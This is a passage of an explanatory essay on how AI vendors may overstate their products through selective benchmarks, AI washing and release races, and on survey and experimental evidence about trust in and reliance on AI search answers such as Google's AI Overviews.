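A vendor can also inflate a score without knowing it, by testing many versions of a model and reporting the best result. Suppose a company tests ten versions, each on a fresh set of 400 questions, and every version would be right 80% of the time in the long run. Chance alone gives each score a typical error of two percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02). Even if the company measures every score properly, the highest of ten will average about 83%, and the highest of 27 about 84%, though the top-scoring version is no better than the others.

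In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They found that some large companies could test several versions privately before choosing one to release, and identified 27 that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. They suggest that some of the leaderboard's problems may have grown gradually out of design choices and concessions to large providers.

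The operators disputed the analysis, saying that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The rule prevents a company from claiming a public ranking for a version that nobody else can use, but it doesn't remove the inflation if votes from the private tests count toward the published score. Testing many versions is ordinary engineering, and if the versions differ in quality, the winner is probably better. The company can get a fair score by testing the winner again on new questions or with new votes.

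Vendors also choose which benchmarks to mention. OpenAI's launch announcement described GPT-6 Astra as state-of-the-art in software engineering, among other fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Epoch's overall index with 166 but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Both statements can be true because OpenAI and Epoch used different sets of benchmarks. A customer who reads only the announcement wouldn't know that another reasonable choice of tests puts a rival ahead.

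Sometimes the benchmark itself is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and found 16 with official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered one of those correctly would be marked wrong. The researchers selected these 99 for a particular kind of reasoning, so the error rate may not apply to the rest of the exam. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch, in its latest reviews, graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four.

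### Benchmark gains that became real gains

Vendors who promise rapid progress have often been right, and critics who cite old failures can be badly out of date. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" or "3" in each of ten tries. Another model from the same company, DeepSeek-R1, could already count letters reliably because it spelled out the word before answering. Yet people often cited errors like V3's as evidence that language models couldn't do simple reasoning.

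Low scores on Humanity's Last Exam stopped being current evidence of weakness almost as quickly. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that the exam's designers rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer, so low scores at its release in early 2025 partly reflected that selection. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Gemini 3 later scored 48.4%. This is real progress on difficult questions, but it doesn't show that the model had become more useful at work.

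Tests that use paid work give better evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare AI work on freelance projects, such as architecture and video animation, with what a paid professional delivered. At the benchmark's release, the best AI system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, helped in part by better software around the model, but it still fell short on about five projects out of six.

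Reliability is improving too. On Kelly and colleagues' test of 16 right answers, Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, tried Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models, before its launch and wrote that its remaining weaknesses were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). Kelly and colleagues' results don't fully support that, because the model still made mistakes on easy questions, especially ones with images. But their questions came from a search for weaknesses, while Mollick was describing ordinary use, so his impression may be accurate for the work he gave it.

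Epoch's results suggest that progress on tests carries over unevenly to work. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led its hand-graded test with an average of 65%. In November, Fable 5.2 scored about 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. If both rounds used the same tasks and grading, Anthropic's new version was much better at Epoch's tasks but OpenAI's was no better, even though it had improved from 83.4% to 92.4% on Kelly and colleagues' test.

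## Whether commercial incentives cause overselling

Critics of the AI industry often explain overstated claims by money. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion that serves as the fourth:

1. Companies gain from strong claims, through investment, market share, recruits and the chance to release a product before a rival does.
2. Buyers can't easily check the claims.
3. The penalties for a false claim are small, late or uncertain.
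4. Companies' claims therefore drift beyond the evidence.

The critics don't all blame the same people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use "AI snake oil", the title of their 2024 book, to mean AI that does not and cannot work as advertised. They apply the term mainly to software that supposedly predicts people's behavior, such as who will commit a crime, and they blame researchers and journalists as well as companies for hype. In *The AI Con* (2025), linguist Emily Bender and sociologist Alex Hanna go further and treat "AI" itself as a marketing term. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) that companies have promised far more than unreliable language models can deliver, and that governments should regulate these companies.

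### When exaggeration pays

Suppose a company could earn an extra $10 million by exaggerating how accurate its product is. If someone exposes the exaggeration, the company loses $50 million in sales, legal costs and reputation. Call the gain G, the loss L and the chance of exposure p. A company that cares only about money exaggerates when

G > p × L.

Suppose an exaggerated claim would earn a company $10 million but cost it $50 million if exposed. The expected loss is $5 million if the chance of exposure is 10% and $15 million if it is 30%, so exaggeration is profitable on average only when the chance is below 20%. Rapid progress makes exaggeration more tempting, because the product may match the claim before anyone tests it.

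A rival changes the calculation. Suppose companies A and B have equally good products and split $100 million in profit. If only one of them exaggerates, it takes $70 million. Exaggeration costs either company $10 million in expected penalties. Their profits, in millions of dollars, are then:

| | B is accurate | B exaggerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is accurate | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 60 |
| A exaggerates | A 60, B 30 | A 40, B 40 |

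A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $10 million more by exaggerating, whatever the other does, so both exaggerate and earn $40 million each. If neither had exaggerated, each would have earned $50 million.

The result depends on the numbers used. If the expected penalty were $25 million, accuracy would be more profitable whatever the other company did. A rival also has a motive to expose false claims, which raises the chance that they are caught. Competition could therefore make companies more or less honest, and evidence is needed to determine which.

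### What companies gain from talking about AI

In the third quarter of 2025, investors valued startups that use or develop AI at 20 times their revenue and other startups at 8 times, according to *AI Startups Keep Their Market Edge in Q3 2025* (2025), by the law firm Fenwick. At those rates, a startup with $5 million in revenue would be worth $100 million with AI and $40 million without it. Fenwick attributes part of the gap to very large deals, and AI startups may also grow faster, so the label alone probably isn't worth $60 million. But founders who can easily claim the label still have a financial reason to do so.

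Finance researchers have looked for effects of the temptation to oversell by studying AI washing, which is making false or exaggerated claims about whether a product or company uses AI, or about what its AI does. In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) compared what 721 US public companies told investors with whom they employed between 2016 and 2024. Li measured "AI talk" from executives' prepared remarks on quarterly earnings calls, and "AI walk" as the share of a company's jobs that involved AI, based on employees' résumés.

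Companies that talked more about AI also tended to employ more AI staff, because large, rich companies did more of both. But when a company talked about AI more than usual, it did not then hire more AI staff, even over two years. Hiring is an imperfect test of sincerity, since a company can abandon a plan in good faith. Still, AI hiring predicted later AI patents, while AI talk did not.

Talking more about AI raised companies' share prices only briefly. In a later summary of the research, Li reports that an increase of one standard deviation in AI talk, a fairly large but not unusual change, raised a company's shares by 0.2% over three days relative to what would otherwise be expected. Within a year, the effect had reversed to −1.9%. A similar increase in AI staff had no immediate effect but came with a gain of 9.3% over 12 months.

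A shareholder who keeps the shares for a year is therefore worse off, while people who sell early or whose pay depends on the share price gain. Li found that after the release of ChatGPT, companies whose chief executives' wealth was most sensitive to the share price talked more about AI without a matching increase in hiring. Companies also talked much more about AI on calls held within a week of an upcoming sale of new shares, and investors rewarded that talk roughly seven times as much as at other times. Enthusiasm alone does not easily explain this timing. If companies were selling shares to pay for AI projects they sincerely wanted, their AI hiring should have risen too.

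*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) found a similar pattern in China. It compared listed companies' AI rhetoric from 2018 to mid-2025 with their patents, investment and spending on technical staff. Rhetoric didn't predict investment, and the gap between the two was wider at companies that had trouble raising money. Shares in companies with a lot of empty rhetoric did unusually well for three to six months and unusually badly over the following six. Long-term investors, some of whom visited the companies, were among those who sold. The measure of rhetoric relied partly on an AI model's rating of how exaggerated the companies' slides were, so it may include that model's mistakes. But *Speculation in the Age of AI*, which used a different measure, also found that investors initially overvalued AI-washing companies for about three quarters.

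The dissertation *Does technological peer pressure distort the informativeness of corporate AI investment disclosure?* (Ju, 2026) ranked each company against its peers by how much AI investment it reported and by how much it appeared to have made. Companies under more pressure from their rivals' technology tended to rank higher on reported investment than on apparent investment. AI breakthroughs, which increased the pressure from outside, had the same effect, which suggests that the pressure was a cause of the gap. The companies that overstated most attracted more capital but did not perform better. Because the measure compares ranks, it can identify which companies overstate more than their peers, but not whether companies overstate on average.

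Competition can also discourage companies from describing their AI plans, since doing so may help rivals copy them. An earlier abstract of the study, *Caught up in the AI rat race*, reports that peer pressure had no effect on overstatement where this concern was strong.

These findings apply only indirectly to the companies that sell AI search. Li excluded technology companies to study businesses that use AI rather than sell it, and the research covers claims about investing in AI, not claims about the accuracy of AI answers. For Google, the gain probably comes more from users than from a three-day rise in its shares. In an October 2025 interview, transcribed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Watch Google's Liz Reid Interviewed By WSJ On AI Search* (2025), Reid said that people decide in a split second whether a question is worth picking up the phone for, and that they ask more questions if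 they expect a quick, reliable answer. She said these extra searches roughly made up for the ad clicks that Google lost to AI Overviews.

By this account, Google profits when users believe its answers are reliable, whether or not they are. In the long run, giving reliable answers may be the cheapest way to maintain that belief. How long a company can maintain it without reliable answers depends on how well its users can judge the answers.

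### Why buyers have trouble checking

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities a buyer can inspect before purchase, such as a shirt's color, from those a buyer learns only by using the product, such as a wine's taste. Economists call products of the second type experience goods. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added qualities that are expensive to judge even after purchase. Products that depend on these are credence goods. Car repair is the usual example, because a driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

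Some AI answers are easier for users to check than others. Someone who asks when a restaurant opens will learn at the door whether the answer was right, but someone who asks whether a mole looks dangerous may not find out for years, and may never connect the outcome with the answer. Users can immediately judge how fast an answer arrives and how well it is written, so a company that wants to please them has a stronger incentive to improve speed and writing than accuracy on questions nobody checks.

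Even when each answer is easy to check, one person rarely checks enough of them to tell which product is more accurate. Suppose one product is wrong 10% of the time and another 5%, and a buyer carefully checks 20 answers from each. The buyer should expect two errors from the worse product and one from the better. But the worse product has a 39% chance of making at most one error, and the better one has a 26% chance of making two or more, so many careful buyers would pick the wrong product.

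*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) used an experiment with 936 people to test what keeps sellers of credence goods honest. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive service but didn't know which. The seller posted prices. If the buyer agreed to trade, the seller learned which service the buyer needed, then chose which one to provide and which price to charge. A seller could therefore provide the cheap service to someone who needed the expensive one and keep the difference.

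The researchers varied whether sellers had to provide a good enough service, whether they had to charge for what they had actually provided, whether buyers could recognize sellers from earlier rounds, and whether buyers could choose among sellers. Only the first requirement, which the researchers call liability, made a large difference. Reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still often provided too little.

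The parallel in AI search would be a company that sends a hard question to a small, cheap model and presents the answer with the same confidence as any other. It isn't exact, because the sellers in the experiment knew what each buyer needed, while an AI company often doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. Reputation works better for experience goods, whose quality buyers can judge after use. Dulleck and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran in which sellers of such goods behaved better when they could build a reputation, and better still when they had to compete. Users may therefore punish a search engine that is wrong about opening hours much more effectively than one wrong about drug interactions.

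Buyers can also rely on researchers, who have published error rates that no individual user could measure. But a vendor can refuse researchers access, as Thomson Reuters did at first, and the product may change before the results appear.

### Small, late or uncertain penalties

AI washing often has few legal or reputational consequences, according to research reviewed in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026), and in China it has even made bank loans easier to get. Penalties do exist. *AI Washing* (2026), by the US law firm Debevoise, reports investigations by several states and a growing number of private lawsuits, including some by customers who say they paid extra for an "AI-powered" product that was no better than the alternatives. But these cases take time. Apple settled with its customers almost two years after promising the new Siri.

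The public may not punish boasts very severely either. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, ran an experiment with 401 people on companies that falsely claimed to use AI and companies that falsely denied it. The false denials drew much harsher moral judgments. The experiment tested only claims about whether a company uses AI, so people might react differently to a false claim about medical accuracy.

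Some companies appear to adjust their claims to the legal risk. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes companies that use cautious language in their annual reports, where a false statement has legal consequences, and make stronger claims in promotional videos, investor events and social media. If so, penalties restrain claims, but only where the penalties apply.

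Alphabet's shares fell after Bard made an error about a telescope in an advertisement, and shareholders lost far more than any advertisement could have earned. This is the best-known case that seems to refute the idea that errors cost companies little. But the error was easy to see, and a subtler exaggeration would probably have gone unnoticed. And if worry about competition from Microsoft explains much of the fall, investors were punishing Google partly for being slow, which would have increased the pressure to release products early.

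### The release race of 2023

Google had strong language models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it had not put them in a chatbot for the public. Reid said in the 2025 interview that problems with speed and quality had kept the technology mostly behind the scenes in Search. Employees told Bloomberg that the company was also wary of ethical problems. Bloomberg's report, which Insurance Journal republished as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on interviews with 18 current and former workers and on internal documents.

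According to that report, Google's leaders declared a competitive "code red" by December 2022 and became more willing to take risks. That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told staff that some products might not need to meet the old standards before release. She said a score of "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, but child safety still required 100%.

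One employee who tested Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. In February 2023, an employee wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple facts. In March, according to Bloomberg's sources, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of the governance team had concluded that Bard wasn't ready. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterward.

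Gennai disputed this account, saying the decision wasn't one person's. Gennai said they had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who judged it "appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch" with guardrails and disclaimers. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* also reports the defense that Bard was a preview and that demonstrations did not typically go through the same review. An anonymous source from Google flatly rejected that explanation. Other employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

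The timing is good evidence that competition sped up the release. Google had the technology before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 but became willing to release it only afterward. Fear of losing customers wasn't necessarily the only reason for the change, because ChatGPT's release also showed that people would enjoy a chatbot that made mistakes. But the fear was reasonable, since Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the search engine on its devices.

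The episode is weaker evidence of overselling, because Google modestly called Bard an "experiment" when it released it. Employees said that leaders chose the word because they thought the public might then forgive the product's faults. In the earlier formula, the label reduced L, the loss if someone exposed a fault. So competition seems to have lowered the quality Google required before release more clearly than it inflated Google's claims. Either change can widen the gap between claims and products. The gap widened more obviously in May 2024, when Google put AI Overviews above its ordinary results without asking users to try an experiment first. Platformer pointed out at the time that Google could have started with a few narrow subjects.

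Bloomberg's account covers Google, so it doesn't reveal whether Microsoft's staff gave similar warnings about Bing.

### Why good products might keep sellers honest

Economists have a well-known reason to doubt that sellers can mislead buyers for long. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller can't gain by hiding anything, so the best policy is to print the exact number.

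Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesperson who can conceal any of several pieces of information about a product but can't misreport them. Buyers who can tell that something is missing treat the omission as very bad news, so the salesperson reveals everything.

Applied to AI search, the result implies that the company with the most accurate product should publish its error rate, that the second-best company should then publish its own to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and so on. Google said that AI Overviews were as accurate as featured snippets but did not publish the accuracy rate. By the same reasoning, a fully skeptical reader would assume that the rate was unimpressive. Google may have had other reasons for keeping it private, such as fear that any rate below 100% would produce bad headlines.

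The theory depends on several conditions that often don't hold for AI companies. It assumes that sellers tell the truth, so it doesn't apply when they make false claims. Their statements must also be easy to verify. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which no one can check because "best" has no clear meaning. Puffery about AI can't be checked for the same reason. In Milgrom's version, buyers must also be able to notice that information is missing, but a customer who sees a model's results on ten benchmarks usually can't tell whether the company ran ten or thirty.

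Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) list two further assumptions: that disclosure costs nothing, and that the seller always has the information and the market knows it. The second is important for AI, because a company may never have measured its product's accuracy on real questions. Suppose half of all products are right 95% of the time and half are right 75% of the time, and the sellers of 40% of each kind have never measured. Sellers who know they have a 95% product announce it, and the rest stay silent. The silent group then consists of the unmeasured products, which are 40% of the market and average 85%, and the products that sellers know to be bad, which are 30% of the market. A buyer who works this out should expect a silent product to be right

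(0.40 × 85% + 0.30 × 75%) / 0.70 ≈ 81%

of the time. The seller who knows that a product scores 75% gains by saying nothing, even with perfectly rational buyers. The seller might also gain by not measuring at all.

Real buyers are also less skeptical than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which senders with private information disclosed it to receivers when it was favorable and withheld it when it wasn't. The senders predicted fairly accurately how receivers would react. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

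Grossman's solution for products whose quality is too expensive to verify is a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers can then be suspicious of any seller who refuses to offer one. An AI company could offer to pay for losses from wrong answers. But Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. The chance of a wrong answer also depends on what the user asks and how, so even the seller of a good product might hesitate to offer a full warranty.

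### Limitations and warnings

AI companies publish some things that a purely cynical seller would hide, such as Google's admission that AI Mode can be confidently wrong and the computer-task score in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. These disclosures count against the idea that companies always say whatever sells best. They count less against the more moderate claim that companies disclose faults when doing so does them little harm. A general warning that AI makes mistakes applies equally to every competitor and may help the company in court.

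Critics say that when executives warn that future AI could be dangerous, they are also advertising its power. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that when Google's managers discussed ethics in public, they tended to talk about a hypothetical all-powerful technology rather than harms that were already possible, and that some people in the field criticized this as a form of marketing. Bender and Hanna, more broadly, group those who promise that AI will save the world with those who fear that it will destroy it, since both assume that it is enormously powerful.

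A warning can be good advertising and still be sincere, or correct, so its effect on sales isn't evidence of the motive behind it. The harm it could do to the company's business is a better guide. A company risks little by saying that a future model may be too powerful to control, and the claim may impress investors. But it could lose customers immediately if it said that its current product gives a wrong answer to one medical question in ten. Holding back a product hurts the business even more. Google's caution before ChatGPT let a smaller company take the lead, so it is hard to dismiss as marketing.

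### Optimism, poor tests and the press

Companies may also overstate what a product can do because the people who build it sincerely overrate it. They see its best results, they know what the next version will do, and those who doubted the project may have left. In a student commentary on AI startups, Nisli draws the legal line at fabrication, distinguishing a founder who is too hopeful about real technology from one who has none.

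Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems looks more like this kind of mistake than a calculated lie. The mathematician who ran the website was sure to see the post and could easily refute it, so p in the formula was close to 1. A calculating company would not have made the claim.

Poor measurement is another possible cause. A company can honestly report a good score from a test that rewards guessing or leaves out the questions users ask. Reid's interview suggests that measurement is also difficult because people want different things from an answer. Someone brainstorming may prefer an imperfect start to being told, in Reid's words, "Sorry, I'm not 100% sure." A company that measures whether users found answers helpful could get excellent results from answers that are often slightly wrong.

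The press can also inflate a company's claim, as it did by labeling Reid's hedged statement about AI Overviews "No hallucinations." But this can't explain the LexisNexis and Apple advertisements, which came from the companies themselves.

Incentives can also lead companies to overstate capabilities by mistake. A company in a hurry has less time to test, promotes people who believe in the product, and has little reason to question a flattering score, so its claims can exceed the evidence without anyone lying. To distinguish mistakes from deception, researchers need to know what the company knew and when.

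The most direct evidence on whether commercial incentives caused an overstated claim would be internal test results from before the claim was made public. If the tests contradicted the claim and the people who made it had seen them, neither sincere optimism nor poor measurement would explain it well. If the tests agreed with the claim but were badly designed, poor measurement would be the likelier cause. Drafts could also show whether the marketing department removed qualifiers, such as "usually", that engineers had included. The messages about Bard come closest to this kind of record, but they conflict with a decision to release a product rather than with a specific statement about its accuracy.

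Outsiders can look for weaker signs. If an executive is cautious in a regulatory filing and extravagant in a video the same week, the executive probably knows the stronger claim is risky, although a lawyer may have edited the filing. If a company's claims become more modest when penalties rise, and its product hasn't changed, incentives must have influenced the claims. Sincere optimists should also believe their claims in private, so their companies should hire and spend as if the claims were true, which Li's companies did not do. The makers of AI search keep most of the comparable records private, though a trial could make them public.

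## How wrong answers affect trust and reliance

Google profits when people expect its answers to be quick and reliable, according to Liz Reid. The harm a wrong answer does depends on what people do with it. Trust is what people say they believe about AI answers, while reliance is how they use them, such as acting on an answer without opening any of the pages it cites. Calibration is how well reliance matches accuracy. A well-calibrated user relies on AI answers where they are usually right and checks or avoids them where they are often wrong.

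People with well-calibrated trust can still leave some answers unchecked. Suppose an answer has a 9% chance of being wrong, as AI Overviews had on SimpleQA in February 2026, and takes two minutes to check. If checking always catches an error, it saves time on average only when a wrong answer would waste more than 2 / 0.09, or about 22 minutes. A sensible person might accept the year a museum opened without checking it but check the dose of a drug, even though they trust Google equally in both cases.

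### What people say in surveys

AP-NORC, a research center of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, polled 1,036 US adults in July and August 2026 for *State of the Facts 2026*. It asked how confident they were that "information from artificial intelligence, chatbots or search results, is reliable and factual". Of those polled, 9% were extremely or very confident, 41% were somewhat confident, and 49% were not very or not at all confident. That last share was 61% in 2023 and 64% in 2024. The 15-point drop since 2024 is too large to be chance, so Americans have become noticeably less distrustful.

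Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports an August 2025 survey of 5,153 US adults. Of those who had seen AI summaries in search results, 53% had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* covers a survey that summer of about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US). Half of those who had encountered AI answers in search said they trusted them. Trust was lower in the UK and higher in Japan.

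The wording of a survey's answer options matters as much as the choice of respondents. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, as reported by AI Directory, 21% of Americans said they trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, and another 49% said some of the time. A headline could put the share who trust AI at 21% or 70%, depending on whether it counts the second group. "Some of the time" may well be the most sensible answer about a product that is usually right.

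Trust in AI answers is lower for news. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 20% of people across the countries surveyed trusted answers from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted news in general. In the UK, 6% trusted chatbot answers, according to Press Gazette. But trust was 44% among people who use chatbots for news, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, 7% of US adults said they relied on AI for news a great deal or a fair amount, and 57% didn't use it for news at all, according to Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026).

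### How often people open the cited pages

People seem to check the sources of AI search answers less often than they say they do. In a Reuters Institute survey of six countries, 33% of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links in them, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Particle.news' *Google AI Overviews Halve Clicks as Google and Pew Disagree on Impact* reports that they clicked a link inside an AI Overview only about 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time when there was an Overview and 15% when there wasn't. The Reuters Institute considers its survey broadly in line with such tracking data, but the 33% figure is hard to reconcile with a 1% click rate.

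Pew's comparison is limited because Google shows Overviews more often on some kinds of search, and people might click less on those searches anyway. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomized experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 randomly chosen participants, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and 295 got AI Mode whenever they searched. In the first two groups, more than 95% noticed no change or weren't sure.

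Google triggered an Overview on about 42% of these people's searches, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues measured for trending queries. The results for the two main groups were:

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks to websites per search, all searches that triggered an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Same, Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Same, Overview lower on the page | 0.68 | 0.69 |
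| Clicks to websites per search, no Overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without a click to a website, Overview triggered | 72% | 54% |

Overviews therefore cut non-ad clicks to websites by about 38% on the searches where they appeared. Ad clicks didn't change. The extension didn't alter pages without an Overview, so those searches served as a check, and the two groups behaved almost identically on them. PPC Land reports that a June 2026 revision of the study puts the reduction at 39.8%. Agarwal and Sen also report that links inside Overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks.

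Someone who doesn't click a link may not need a second page, for example if they only want to know how long a film is. The researchers didn't check whether the Overviews were correct, so their data can't show how often people accepted a wrong one. But an Overview at the top of the page makes people less likely to open another page that might correct it.

### Google's claims about satisfaction and better clicks

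Google described the effects of AI Overviews more favorably in its March 2025 guide, writing that people who use them "actually use Search more and are more satisfied with their results". It added that clicks from pages with Overviews are "higher quality", because users are more likely to spend more time on the site. The guide gives no figures for these claims.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment bears on all three claims. People without Overviews made about five fewer searches in two weeks than people with them, who averaged 98. The margin of error is about 17 searches, so the experiment neither confirms nor rules out that Overviews modestly increase searching. At the end of the study, both groups rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5, with no meaningful difference. Agarwal and Sen's later analysis found no difference in how long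 people stayed on the websites they opened or how often they left immediately, which counts against the claim of higher-quality clicks.

Google's statement could still be true but misleading. If Google compared people who use Overviews with people who don't, the first group may contain more enthusiastic searchers, and their satisfaction would then be weak evidence of what Overviews do. Random assignment removes that difference between the groups. Google could easily run a much larger experiment of the same kind, and publishing it would be the best response to this one.

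The satisfaction result is also limited because the questions were about Google Search as a whole, and more than half of the searches had no Overview to hide. Even if Overviews saved a few seconds on the rest, hiding them might not change people's ratings, especially if they didn't notice anything was missing. The result is fairly good evidence that Overviews don't make a large difference to how people feel about searching on a desktop computer, but it doesn't show that Overviews are useless.

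People who got AI Mode for every search gave much lower ratings, between 2.9 and 3.2 on the same three questions. Many dropped out or installed another extension to avoid it, and those who stayed probably disliked it less than those who left. Participants hadn't chosen AI Mode, so their ratings don't measure how satisfied its voluntary users are.

### What citations, warnings and visible errors do

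Citations let readers check an answer, which should help them judge how much to trust it, but they may also raise trust among readers who don't check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding et al., 2025), people saw chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. They trusted the answers more when there were citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

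The Reuters Institute's survey seems to suggest the opposite, since 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. It suggests that people mainly use links to read further, not to verify, although some may trust the answers because they clicked and found that the pages supported them. In both studies, people chose whether to click, so neither can establish how checking affects trust.

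In the health test by Agnoli and colleagues, citations were a poor guide to accuracy and were missing more often on risky questions. Google gave no sources in 17.6% of Overviews on the riskiest questions, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% on the least risky. Readers therefore more often lack sources to check on questions where a mistake could do the most harm.

A warning within an answer can change what people do. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

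Google's warning that "AI can make mistakes" is the same on every Overview. The experiment supports expressing doubt in the wording of an answer, but it doesn't show that a permanent disclaimer like Google's has any effect.

AI summaries may also influence opinions. Xu and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which reading AI summaries on mock search pages shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. People should change their minds when they read something true and relevant, but the shift is a problem if the summary is wrong or one-sided and they don't open anything else.

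In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting mistakes were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when it had done better than the human. They forgave the same mistakes more readily in a person. But the participants saw the correct result after each forecast. Someone who asks a search engine about a skin mole usually doesn't learn whether the answer was right, so errors may reduce reliance much less in AI search than in the laboratory.

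### Why people use answers they say they distrust

AI use has grown quickly while many people say they distrust it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. Six in ten said they read AI summaries in search results. About half used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*), although Pew had changed the question slightly.

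Most of the contradiction disappears once users and non-users are separated. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) asked 1,090 US adults in November 2025 how often they used AI in their personal lives and how much they trusted its information. Multiplying the size of each group by the share of it that had little or no trust gives the last column:

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Some or a lot of trust | Distrustful users, as a share of all adults |
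| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 4% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 4% |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 11% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 30% |

The adults who distrust AI and those who use it most are mostly different people. About half of adults had little or no trust in AI, and some 60% of them said they never used it. Only about 8% of adults distrusted AI and used it at least weekly.

Familiarity with AI may build confidence in it, as NORC suggests, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it. Agarwal and Sen's experiment offers a limited test. Participants spent two weeks with Overviews, without them or with AI Mode, and at the end their trust in AI-generated information did not differ meaningfully between groups. A longer period might make a difference, or familiarity may matter only when people choose the product.

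Some people who distrust AI still rely on its answers. For AI Overviews, the best-supported explanation is their placement at the top of the page. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Overviews reduced clicks only when they appeared there. The researchers didn't randomize the position, so searches with lower Overviews may have differed in other ways. The effect also appeared among people who had rated their trust in AI at 3 or lower on a five-point scale, who opened about 0.19 more websites per search when the extension hid the Overview. The increase was about 0.27 for people with more trust, but the difference between the groups could have been chance.

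Someone who says they never use AI may still read Google's AI Overviews every day. In AP-NORC's poll, 37% of Americans said they would turn first to an internet search to check a doubtful story about the midterm elections, while 4% would turn first to an AI chatbot. Yet 58% had little or no trust in AI-powered search results about the outcome of those elections. Google shows Overviews less often on political topics, but some people who search to avoid AI will still get an AI answer.

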